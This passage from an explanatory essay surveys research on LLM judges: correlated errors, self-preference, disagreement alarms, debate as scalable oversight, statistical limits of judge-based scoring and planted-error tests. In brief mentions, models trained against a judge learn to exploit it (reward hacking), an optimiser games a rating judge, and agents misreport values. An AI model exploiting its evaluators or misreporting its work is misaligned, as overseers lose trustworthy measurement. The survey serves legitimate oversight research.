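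Current models are much stronger, but they still fail some easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, which might change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture.

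Each model answered every question six times. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

If every try failed independently, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all sixteen tries right in only 61% of families. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and would get 97.5% of questions right four times in a row, so it repeated nearly all its mistakes. Asking it the same question again would seldom have exposed them.

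Close variants of a question are more revealing. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four variants, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lacked the ability but often failed to use it reliably. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so comparing their answers might not have revealed the mistake.

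This exam still needs an answer key. The correct answer to a variant can differ from the correct answer to the original, so a judge can't just check that the two answers match each other. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each response with a reference answer that people had checked.

Most of the errors are weak evidence about understanding. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow pointed. Someone who miscounts overlapping keys on a ring still understands counting. More time to reason helped far less with images than with symbols. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for whole families from 55% to 97.5% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

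A smaller group of errors looks more like a lack of understanding. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with its key condition changed. The claim that ice floats in alcohol because of its lattice is the same kind of mistake.

The exam also exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group got it wrong. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers collected the questions, but may share weaknesses with the earlier group.

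### Inconsistency in people who understand

People also make slips on questions they understand. Four people answered each of the original exam questions without calculators or other tools, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that made the final version. A reviewer blamed all their mistakes on the people rather than the questions. If everyone made slips at that rate, independently on each try, a person would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Careful people would do better, and nobody has tested people on the variants. But a rule that one error in 16 shows a lack of understanding would probably fail many people who understand the questions.

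The kind of inconsistency matters more than the amount. A person who misses a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence has lost concentration, and will usually correct the list when someone points out the omission. A person who says that ice floats in alcohol, and defends this while agreeing that alcohol is less dense than ice, hasn't understood that an object sinks in a liquid less dense than itself. A judge that only counts contradictions will treat these two errors alike.

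Some apparent contradictions arise only because the judge misreads the answers. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tested whether language models playing poker made moves that matched their conclusions. When a program extracted the conclusions from ordinary text by looking for certain phrases, 22% to 26% of the moves seemed inconsistent. When the models had to state their conclusions explicitly, the figure was 0.7% for Claude Haiku and 1.4% for DeepSeek. An LLM judge whose verdicts vary from one reading to the next could create false contradictions in the same way.

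### Choosing changes that preserve the answer

To test whether answers fit together, a judge must know that two questions should have the same answer, which sometimes takes very little knowledge. Anyone can see that a question repeated word for word should get the same answer. Anyone who has learned the rules of chess can work out that rotating a board without pawns shouldn't change the evaluation of the position. If a program evaluates the two boards differently, that person has caught an error, even if the program beats every grandmaster. So a judge can detect a mistake with far less understanding than it would need to avoid making it, and it can use one well-chosen change to test millions of positions that nobody has assessed.

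For other changes to a question, a judge has to know the subject to tell whether the answer should stay the same. Doubling the width of an ice cube doesn't affect whether it floats. But surface tension can hold up a small steel needle on water, while a much larger steel bar of the same shape sinks. A judge that applied the rule "size makes no difference" to the needle would fail a system that answered both questions correctly.

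Even people who write such variants carefully make many mistakes. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 families of questions that people found easy and threw out 115 (46%) because of ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers, problems with the automatic grading, or variants that had changed the task. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write their rewordings, then removed the invalid ones by hand.

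An LLM judge could save this work by writing and approving the variants itself. But suppose the judge makes the same physics mistake as the tested system and treats ice as floating in every liquid. It will then accept changing "water" to "pure alcohol" as a harmless rewording. The tested system answers that ice floats in both, so the judge passes it as consistent. A better system answers that ice floats in water but sinks in alcohol, and the judge fails it for contradicting itself.

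## Pooling several judges and letting systems argue

A judge that thinks ice floats in every liquid does less harm if other judges can outvote it. Suppose five judges mark an answer, each gives the right verdict 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three judges are:

- all five are right in 16.8% of cases (0.7^5);
- exactly four are right in 36.0% (5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3);
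- exactly three are right in 30.9% (10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2).

If judges are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15%.

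If all five judges make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single judge. Partly shared errors also greatly reduce the benefit of pooling. Suppose every judge is wrong about the same 20% of answers, and each independently judges 87.5% of the rest correctly. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 79% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 80%.

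### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option questions. In another, 349 models answered about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the first dataset and 42% in the second. If they had been picking among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

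Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A faulty answer key could explain part of this, because where the key was wrong, accurate models would agree on the right answer, which would count as a shared error.

Kim and colleagues then marked the models' answers using another model's answers as the key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. To see why, suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker system gets 50 right, all of them among the judge's 70. Both are wrong on the other 30, and if they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, the judge marks 18 wrong answers as correct and gives the system 68. A stronger system gets 90 right, including the judge's 70. The judge marks the other 20 as wrong because they differ from its own answers. Both are wrong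 on the last 10 questions, and at the same 60% rate the judge marks 6 of those answers as correct, for a score of 76. The two systems' scores then differ by 8 points instead of the real 40.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar effect when judges read answers in free text. They first needed a measure of how alike two models are. Two accurate models agree often just by being right, so the measure corrects for expected agreement, as Cohen's kappa does:

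similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two models with the same accuracies and independent errors. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right should agree on 65.3% of them: 64% where both are right, and 1.3% where they happen to choose the same wrong option. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. The full version also takes into account how much probability each model gives to each option.

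Nine judges then marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without reference answers. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more like itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy accounts for some of this, since a good model is more likely to resemble a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

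In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. They warn that this could undermine juries of language models. *SLMJury* (2026) reports an apparent case of this. The best of ten three-judge juries judged 89.61% of answers correctly, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Three judges that were each 88% accurate and made independent errors would have reached 96%. The jury gained almost nothing because its members shared most of their mistakes, and it cost three times as much to run.

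Using a different kind of program may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with cheaper, faster programs called "decision models". The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The judges may all have applied the criteria too literally or learned similar tendencies in training. But the human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the shared errors don't show a lack of understanding.

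### Judges that favour their own answers

The system most similar to a judge is the judge itself. An early paper, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4 favoured its own answers to a significant degree. But a strong model might choose its own answer because that answer is better, so the choice alone doesn't show bias.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models scored the answers, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. Each of the 20 models then chose twice between its own answer and an equal one, with the order swapped the second time. Its self-preference was the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer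 both times, minus how often it chose a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers, at 74% against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, at 19% against a baseline of 42%. More capable models were not reliably fairer. When the biased judges had to compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, their bias fell by 31.5% on average.

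The baseline doesn't rule out every other explanation. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them will choose its own for their length, and comparisons between other models' answers can't correct for that. LLM judges also provided the measure of quality, although it agreed with three experts on about 80% of deliberately difficult pairs.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for much of the self-preference found in earlier studies. A judge that can't answer a question may be just as likely to pass another model's wrong answer as its own. When the researchers compared the two, the apparent self-preference often disappeared. In those cases the judge lacked knowledge, and hiding the author's identity wouldn't have helped. Style seems to matter in other cases. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng reduced judges'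 preference for their own answers by replacing a few words with synonyms. Paraphrasing the answers completely could reverse the preference.

### When every judge has the same gap

A panel does worst when all its members lack the same piece of understanding. If five judges all think that ice floats in every liquid, they will all accept the tested system's false answer that it floats in alcohol. An examiner who looks only at the votes has no reason to suspect a problem, and a unanimous vote looks more convincing than a single opinion. The disciples in Goldman's example, who repeat whatever their teacher says, create the same false impression of support.

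In the first example, with independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right almost 99% of the time. In the example with a 20% blind spot, the five judges unanimously give the right verdict on about 41% of answers and the wrong one on about 20%. A unanimous verdict is therefore right only 67% of the time, which is below the 70% average of a single judge. When the judges split, the majority is right 97% of the time, because they never split on answers in their blind spot. An examiner who sends only the split votes to an expert would never find a blind spot like this one, though real blind spots are less clear-cut.

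### What disagreement can prove

If one judge passes an answer and another fails it, one of them must be wrong, and anyone can see that without knowing the subject. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds an alarm on this principle in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. The user sets a standard for the judges, and a program checks whether any possible set of true labels would let all of them meet it. If there is none, at least one judge is below the standard.

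Suppose the standard is to fail at least 70% of wrong answers and pass at least 70% of correct ones. Two judges mark the same ten answers. Judge A passes nine and Judge B passes four.

1. Judge A failed only one answer. If two or more were wrong, it caught at most half of them. So it meets the standard only if at least nine answers are correct.
2. Judge B passed only four answers. If six or more were correct, it passed at most 67% of them. So it meets the standard only if at most five answers are correct.
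3. The number of correct answers can't be both at least nine and at most five, so at least one judge is below the standard.

The alarm can't show which judge is below the standard. It is Judge B if nine answers are correct, Judge A if four are correct, and both if seven are correct.

If both judges pass the same nine answers, the alarm stays silent, because both judges could be perfect. It would also stay silent if all nine answers were wrong, so agreement among any number of judges can never prove that they are right.

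The alarm doesn't assume that the judges' errors are independent, and it never goes off when every judge meets the standard. But it does assume that each answer has a true label. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that when the alarm goes off, the test may be at fault, for instance because a question has no right answer. An examiner who doubts an existing answer key can also enter it as another judge and see whether it conflicts with the rest.

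### Debate before a weaker judge

Voting uses only the judges' verdicts. In a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge that may be weaker than either picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Unlike an interactive proof, a debate in ordinary language has no mathematical guarantee.

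*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and three rounds of argument. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, some judges got no help, and others questioned a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

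| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The language model judged less accurately without the quotations, because a debater could then invent a story in which its answer was right. It judged best when it saw only the quotations, which suggests that the debaters' arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

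Khan and colleagues also made the systems more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to win. This made the judge more accurate in debates, where an equally skilled opponent could answer, but less accurate when it heard from a single consultant.

This shows that debate can pass on information the judge lacks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used nine tasks to examine the separate question of whether debate can make up for a lack of understanding. In three tasks, only the debaters could read a text. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model.

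Debate gave better results than a single consultant on every task. Most judges who lacked the text also did better with a debate than without help, though they did better still when given the text. On tasks where the judge lacked ability rather than information, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate.

### When the judge checks the argument

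In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found larger gains with newer models in some cases. A strong model wrote a computer program or solved a grid puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker judge read the exchange and judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its answer without a critic.

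The table shows the change in the judge's score out of 100, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked something out for itself instead of relying on what the others said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
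|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, the critic might name an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through that case. Misses fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false alarms hardly changed. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Five pairs are too few to show which difference mattered more. The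 first result also depends on the prompt, and a simpler one reduced the gain to 7.3 points.

Further rounds of argument added nothing after the critic's first objection. This suggests that the critic helped by directing the judge to a place where it could find the error. Proofs and programs have such places, and so does a story if the debaters can quote it.

A critic can't help if it has the same misconception as the system it criticises. Elasky and colleagues found that critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers, not by inventing objections to correct ones. If two copies of a model share the misconception that ice floats in every liquid, the one acting as critic will approve the other's answer, and the judge will get no objection. Assigning the copies opposite sides may help. A copy told to argue that ice sinks in pure alcohol might bring up the densities, which it had ignored when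 it answered the question itself. This only works if someone has included "ice sinks" among the options.

Even then, the judge has to know how to use the densities. If it knows the rule for floating, it can settle the debate by comparing two numbers. Otherwise, it has to choose between an argument about density and one about lattices, and may prefer the more fluent one. In a debate about whether a line of poetry is ironic, the judge can check that the line exists, but the quotation alone doesn't settle whether it is ironic.

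### People, panels and training

People may benefit from debate even where there is no hidden text to quote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a false general belief about the subject. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a clear improvement but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A single consultant made no significant difference.

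LLM judges started much higher, and the effect of debate varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance, and three other leading models hardly changed.

Human judges did best when they voted after the debate. Their majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. This is to be expected, since voting can't help people who are mostly wrong until something else has improved their judgement. Panels of language models gained no significant accuracy from voting, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

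Discussion among the judges often made their judgments worse. The researchers gave some LLM judges true beliefs and others false ones, then let them discuss the debate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges got their beliefs from a prompt, so they may not behave like judges that make mistakes on their own. But *SLMJury* also found that discussion among its judges never did better than the strongest judge taking part.

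Debate may be more useful for training models than for grading their answers. A model trained to please an LLM judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so its scores rise while its answers get worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training models to win debates prevented this collapse in accuracy, presumably because an opponent gains by exposing attempts to exploit the judge. The tests used questions with known answers, and nobody yet knows whether the benefit extends to questions without them. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters did learn to exploit the judge.

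A debate gives a verdict on an answer, and examiners should be careful about extending that verdict to the systems that argued. A model told to argue that ice floats in alcohol will argue badly even if it understands the physics. Its opponent may win by repeating a correct sentence from a textbook without being able to apply it to mercury. The critic's role is more informative, because the critic chooses its own side and has to find the mistake itself. An examiner could test a system's understanding through its skill as a judge, by giving it many answers to criticise, some with hidden errors, and counting how many errors it finds.

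## Testing and correcting the judge on known cases

Giving a system answers with hidden errors also shows how reliable it is as a judge. Someone must already know where the errors are, either because experts labelled the answers or the examiner planted the errors. Without this knowledge, a disagreement between judges is hard to interpret. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, five LLM judges looked for invented claims in answers from an AI dental hygiene coach. On one set of 200 answers, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 21.5% and Granite-4.2-30B flagged 3.5%. Sol may have caught errors that Granite missed, or it may have raised false alarms, and the flags alone can't show which.

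### What true labels show

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, and both a panel of experts and an LLM judge mark every answer:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 795 | 205 | 1,000 |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, describe such a result with three numbers:

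- b is the tested system's true score, the share of its answers that are right (0.9);
- p is the share of right answers that the judge passes (0.85);
- q is the share of wrong answers that the judge fails (0.7).

The judge's agreement with the experts is bp + (1 − b)q, which gives 0.765 + 0.07 = 0.835. The judge's bias is the score it gives the system minus the true score. Passing wrong answers raises the judge's score by (1 − q)(1 − b), or 0.03, and failing right ones lowers it by (1 − p)b, or 0.135. The bias is therefore −0.105, so the judge gives the system a score of 79.5% instead of 90%.

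This judge agrees with the experts 83.5% of the time, but only 70 of the 205 answers it fails are really wrong. A judge that ignored the answers and passed a random 90% of them would agree with the experts 82% of the time. It would also have no bias, but its verdicts would carry no information about any answer. Dorner and colleagues prove that such judges can exist at any level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%.

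*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a real judge whose measured accuracy improved after it stopped giving ratings. The judge rated software from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to a set of reference scores. The second model deleted the instructions. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the surrounding program filled in a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the average reference score than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s had been.

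### Correcting the score

A developer can also use expert labels to correct a biased judge's pass rate. Suppose the judge marks 100,000 new answers from the same system and passes 79.5% of them. On the 1,000 answers that experts labelled, the judge's pass rate was 10.5 percentage points too low, so the developer adds 10.5 points and gets a corrected rate of 90%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

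The correction removes the bias on average, but the corrected score is still uncertain because the developer measured the bias on only 1,000 answers. In this example, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1.25 percentage points. Using only the experts' 1,000 labels would have given a standard error of 0.95 points. The best weighted average of the two gives the corrected score a weight of about 30% and the experts' average a weight of 70%, and has a standard error of 0.87 points.

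The gain depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. If m is the share of answers that the judge passes, the squared correlation is

b / (1 − b) × (p − m)² / [m(1 − m)]

With m = 0.795, this comes to 9 × 0.055² / (0.795 × 0.205), or about 0.17. The judge can therefore multiply the value of each true label by at most 1 / (1 − 0.17), or about 1.2. So 1,000 true labels plus any number of this judge's verdicts are worth at most about 1,200 true labels alone.

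### Why a weaker judge at most doubles the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method (one that is right on average) can do better than this using only the verdicts and labels. Their main theorem shows that if the judge is no better than the system it marks, with agreement of at least one half and no higher than b, the squared correlation is at most one half. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of true labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

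When agreement is no higher than b, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the tested system. The judge's mistakes then make it hard to count the system's, which is what the developer wants to do. Even a very accurate judge can have this problem. Suppose a system gets 990 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also fails 10 right ones. The judge agrees with the experts 99% of the time, but half of its flags are false. Combining its verdicts with 1,000 true labels gives an estimate at most as precise as 1,980 true labels would give alone.

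Real gains were often smaller. Dorner and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B judge other models on a large multiple-choice test. The possible gain exceeded a factor of two only when the judges assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even in some cases where the judge was stronger than the model it judged.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the tested system, the bound for prediction-powered inference rises from two to eight. Reference answers can make a large difference here, as Claude Opus 5.5's results on perovskites show. Calculated from its published error rates, 1,000 true labels would be worth at most about 1,450 when it judged without reference answers, and at least 20,000 when it judged with them. Producing the reference answers may take as much work as labelling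 one system's responses, so the saving comes from using the same answers to judge many systems.

The theorem is about measuring a score, but a judge that does this poorly can still be useful for finding errors. In the first example, an expert who reads the 205 answers that the judge failed will find 70 real mistakes. If she reads 205 answers chosen at random, she will find about 20. This difference matters under Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition of understanding, because a few ridiculous answers can be enough to fail a system.

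### How a worse judge can reverse a ranking

Developers often want to know which of several systems is best. A judge with a constant bias would still rank them correctly, but bias can vary from one system to another. Dorner and colleagues prove that a worse classifier, used as the answer key, can reverse the ranking completely. They assume yes-or-no questions and systems that are right wherever the judge is right. Suppose the judge's own answers are right on 80 of 100 questions:

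| System | True score | Score using the judge's answers as the key |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 95 |
| B | 95 | 85 |
| C | 100 | 80 |

All three systems agree with the judge on the 80 questions it got right. On the other 20, a system matches the key only by making the same mistake as the judge. System C makes no mistakes, so it gets no marks on those questions.

Real systems don't fit these assumptions exactly. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers, which were right 79% of the time, as the answer key for ten leading models, the models' ranking changed a great deal but did not reverse. They also show that an agreement rate of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further information, a ranking is therefore safe only for systems whose scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement.

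### Using limits on the judge's error rates

A developer who knew the judge's error rates could calculate the share of wrong answers from its verdicts. The developer would subtract the false-alarm rate from the share of answers the judge fails, then divide the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the judge in the first table, this is (0.205 − 0.15) / (0.7 − 0.15), which gives the correct 10%. If the developer thought the false-alarm rate was 12% instead of 15%, the result would be 14.7%, and more verdicts from the judge would not correct the error.

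*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a less rigid version of this idea. The method looks for the failure rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate that together make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. It restricts the judge's detection and false-alarm rates to ranges estimated from the human-labelled answers, and these ranges narrow as more labels are added.

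In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. The reduction reached about 30% when Shen and colleagues first grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. The method achieves this by allowing a small bias, so Dorner and colleagues' theorem about unbiased methods doesn't apply to it.

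Shen and colleagues also calculate that if the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, 1,000 true labels and 10,000 further verdicts from the judge in the first table would measure a system about as accurately as 2,700 true labels. Accuracy would keep improving with more verdicts. A judge that makes many mistakes could therefore still measure a system accurately if someone knew how often it made each kind of mistake.

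### Why old error rates may not carry over

Measuring a judge once and reusing its error rates for every new system would take less work. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar kind of reuse in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained three models to judge answers to olympiad-style maths problems. The judges learned from answers by older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and then judged answers by newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each time, the judge had to pick the correct one of two answers from the same model.

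Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points. The judges were fairly small models, and larger ones may adapt better. But a developer who reuses error rates measured on older systems is assuming that new systems fail in the same way, which is least safe when a new system is unusual.

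The labels treated as correct can also be wrong, so they need checking too, which again raises the question of who checks the checker. In one of Wahi's systems, a program reversed some of the lawyers' decisions about contract clauses when loading them. An automatic optimiser then deleted correct rules from the instructions it was tuning to match the wrong labels.

### Planting the errors

Putting an error into a correct answer is a cheap way to make a test case with a known correct verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) makes some changes that turn a good answer bad, which should reverse the judge's verdict, and others that alter only the layout, wording or length, which should not affect it. The harmless changes matter because a judge that tends to reject any altered text would catch many planted errors without recognising them.

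In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) used this method on AI agents that work with simulated hospital records. A typical task was to check a patient's potassium level and order a supplement if it was low. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too large or a skipped blood test. Six LLM judges assessed the copies and the originals separately. Each judge's score was the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of matching originals it flagged, so a judge that flags everything gets 0 and a perfect judge gets 1.

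When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they scored about 0, even though they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Most of the planted errors left the final answer unchanged, so no judge could have found them from that answer alone, however well it understood medicine. When the judges saw the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the hospital records, they scored 0.75 on average. Without the written reasoning, they did at least as well overall and were better at noticing when the agent had misreported a value.

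In some of the remaining misses, the judge found the error but did not treat it as one. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a faulty run. In nine of them, the judge wrote that the reported value contradicted the record and then called the run safe. This resembles the tested system's failure to apply the rule for floating.

Planting errors also makes them more common than in practice. Ghafouri calculates that a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

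### Wrong principles behind right numbers

A planted error tests a judge's understanding best when nothing else in the answer changes. In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) took 60 correct solutions to engineering problems and misstated a rule, criterion or formula in each, without changing any numbers. Similarly, an answer about ice in alcohol could say that an object floats when it is denser than the liquid, then compare the two densities and still correctly conclude that the ice sinks.

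Four LLM judges received the altered steps alongside the correct solution and labelled at most about a third of the misstatements as errors. The best result was 33 out of 60 when a vaguer category for irrelevant or nonsensical steps also counted. The judges raised no false alarms on the unaltered steps, so they weren't answering at random. They may have compared the numbers with those in the correct solution and given less weight to the sentence explaining them.

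Human experts did much better on a similar test. Gull and colleagues hid four defective problem templates among the 30 that each group of three engineers reviewed, and every engineer rejected all four. Those defects were in the templates rather than in solutions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The judges' failure is still serious, because they were given the correct solution and so didn't lack information, and an examiner would want a judge of understanding to notice a misstated principle.

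The opposite problem is that a judge can reach a correct verdict without finding the error. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), language models played court judges and received arguments containing a planted legal error. They adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%, but under ordinary instructions they named and corrected it only 9% of the time. Telling them that this was their duty raised the figure to 25%, and to 84% for Claude Opus 5, the best of them. A test that counts only final rulings would not show whether a model that ignored the error had checked the record or simply remembered how the real case ended.

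### A judge that raised too many alarms

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, uses LLM judges to look for 21 kinds of failure, from mishandling a pupil's crisis to stopping in mid-sentence. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the people who reviewed the judges' flags. One day the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% because a supplier had upgraded the model behind the judge, not because the answers had got worse.

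The team ran some judges up to five times and raised a flag only if every run failed the answer. It also chose a model separately for each kind of failure and rewrote the criteria so that borderline cases would pass. On a test set of 2,482 invented cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags before these changes, of which 24 (0.6%) were genuine, and 88 afterwards, of which 43 (49%) were genuine.

Making a judge more lenient could also have caused it to miss serious failures. The team checked for this with 570 planted failures, and the final judges caught them all. Before the changes, the judge for mathematical errors had caught only 73% of its planted cases.

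The improvement is real but hard to measure exactly. Rohlfs and colleagues checked the first set of flags with both fixed rules and people, but the second set with people only. They chose the final settings using the same 2,482 cases they report results for, so the judge may do worse on new cases. In a table note, they count 20 flags about incomplete answers as genuine, but in the main text they call those flags false. If the note is right, 72% of the final flags were genuine.

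These judges mostly became more cautious, which does not show that they understood more. The planted failures were made obvious on purpose, so catching all of them is weak evidence that the judges would catch subtle ones. Running one model five times also doesn't reveal the failures that the model consistently misses.

Most errors at MagicSchool were false alarms because real failures were rare. In *SLMJury*, where wrong answers were common, 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best judges were misses. Copying MagicSchool's changes in that setting would probably make the judges worse.

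### Verdicts that change with the number of rules

A judge's error rates can also change with how the developer asks the question. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six LLM judges 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. The judges checked each conversation against one rule at a time, and then against all the rules together. A conversation that breaks any one rule also fails the full set, so the two methods should give the same verdict.

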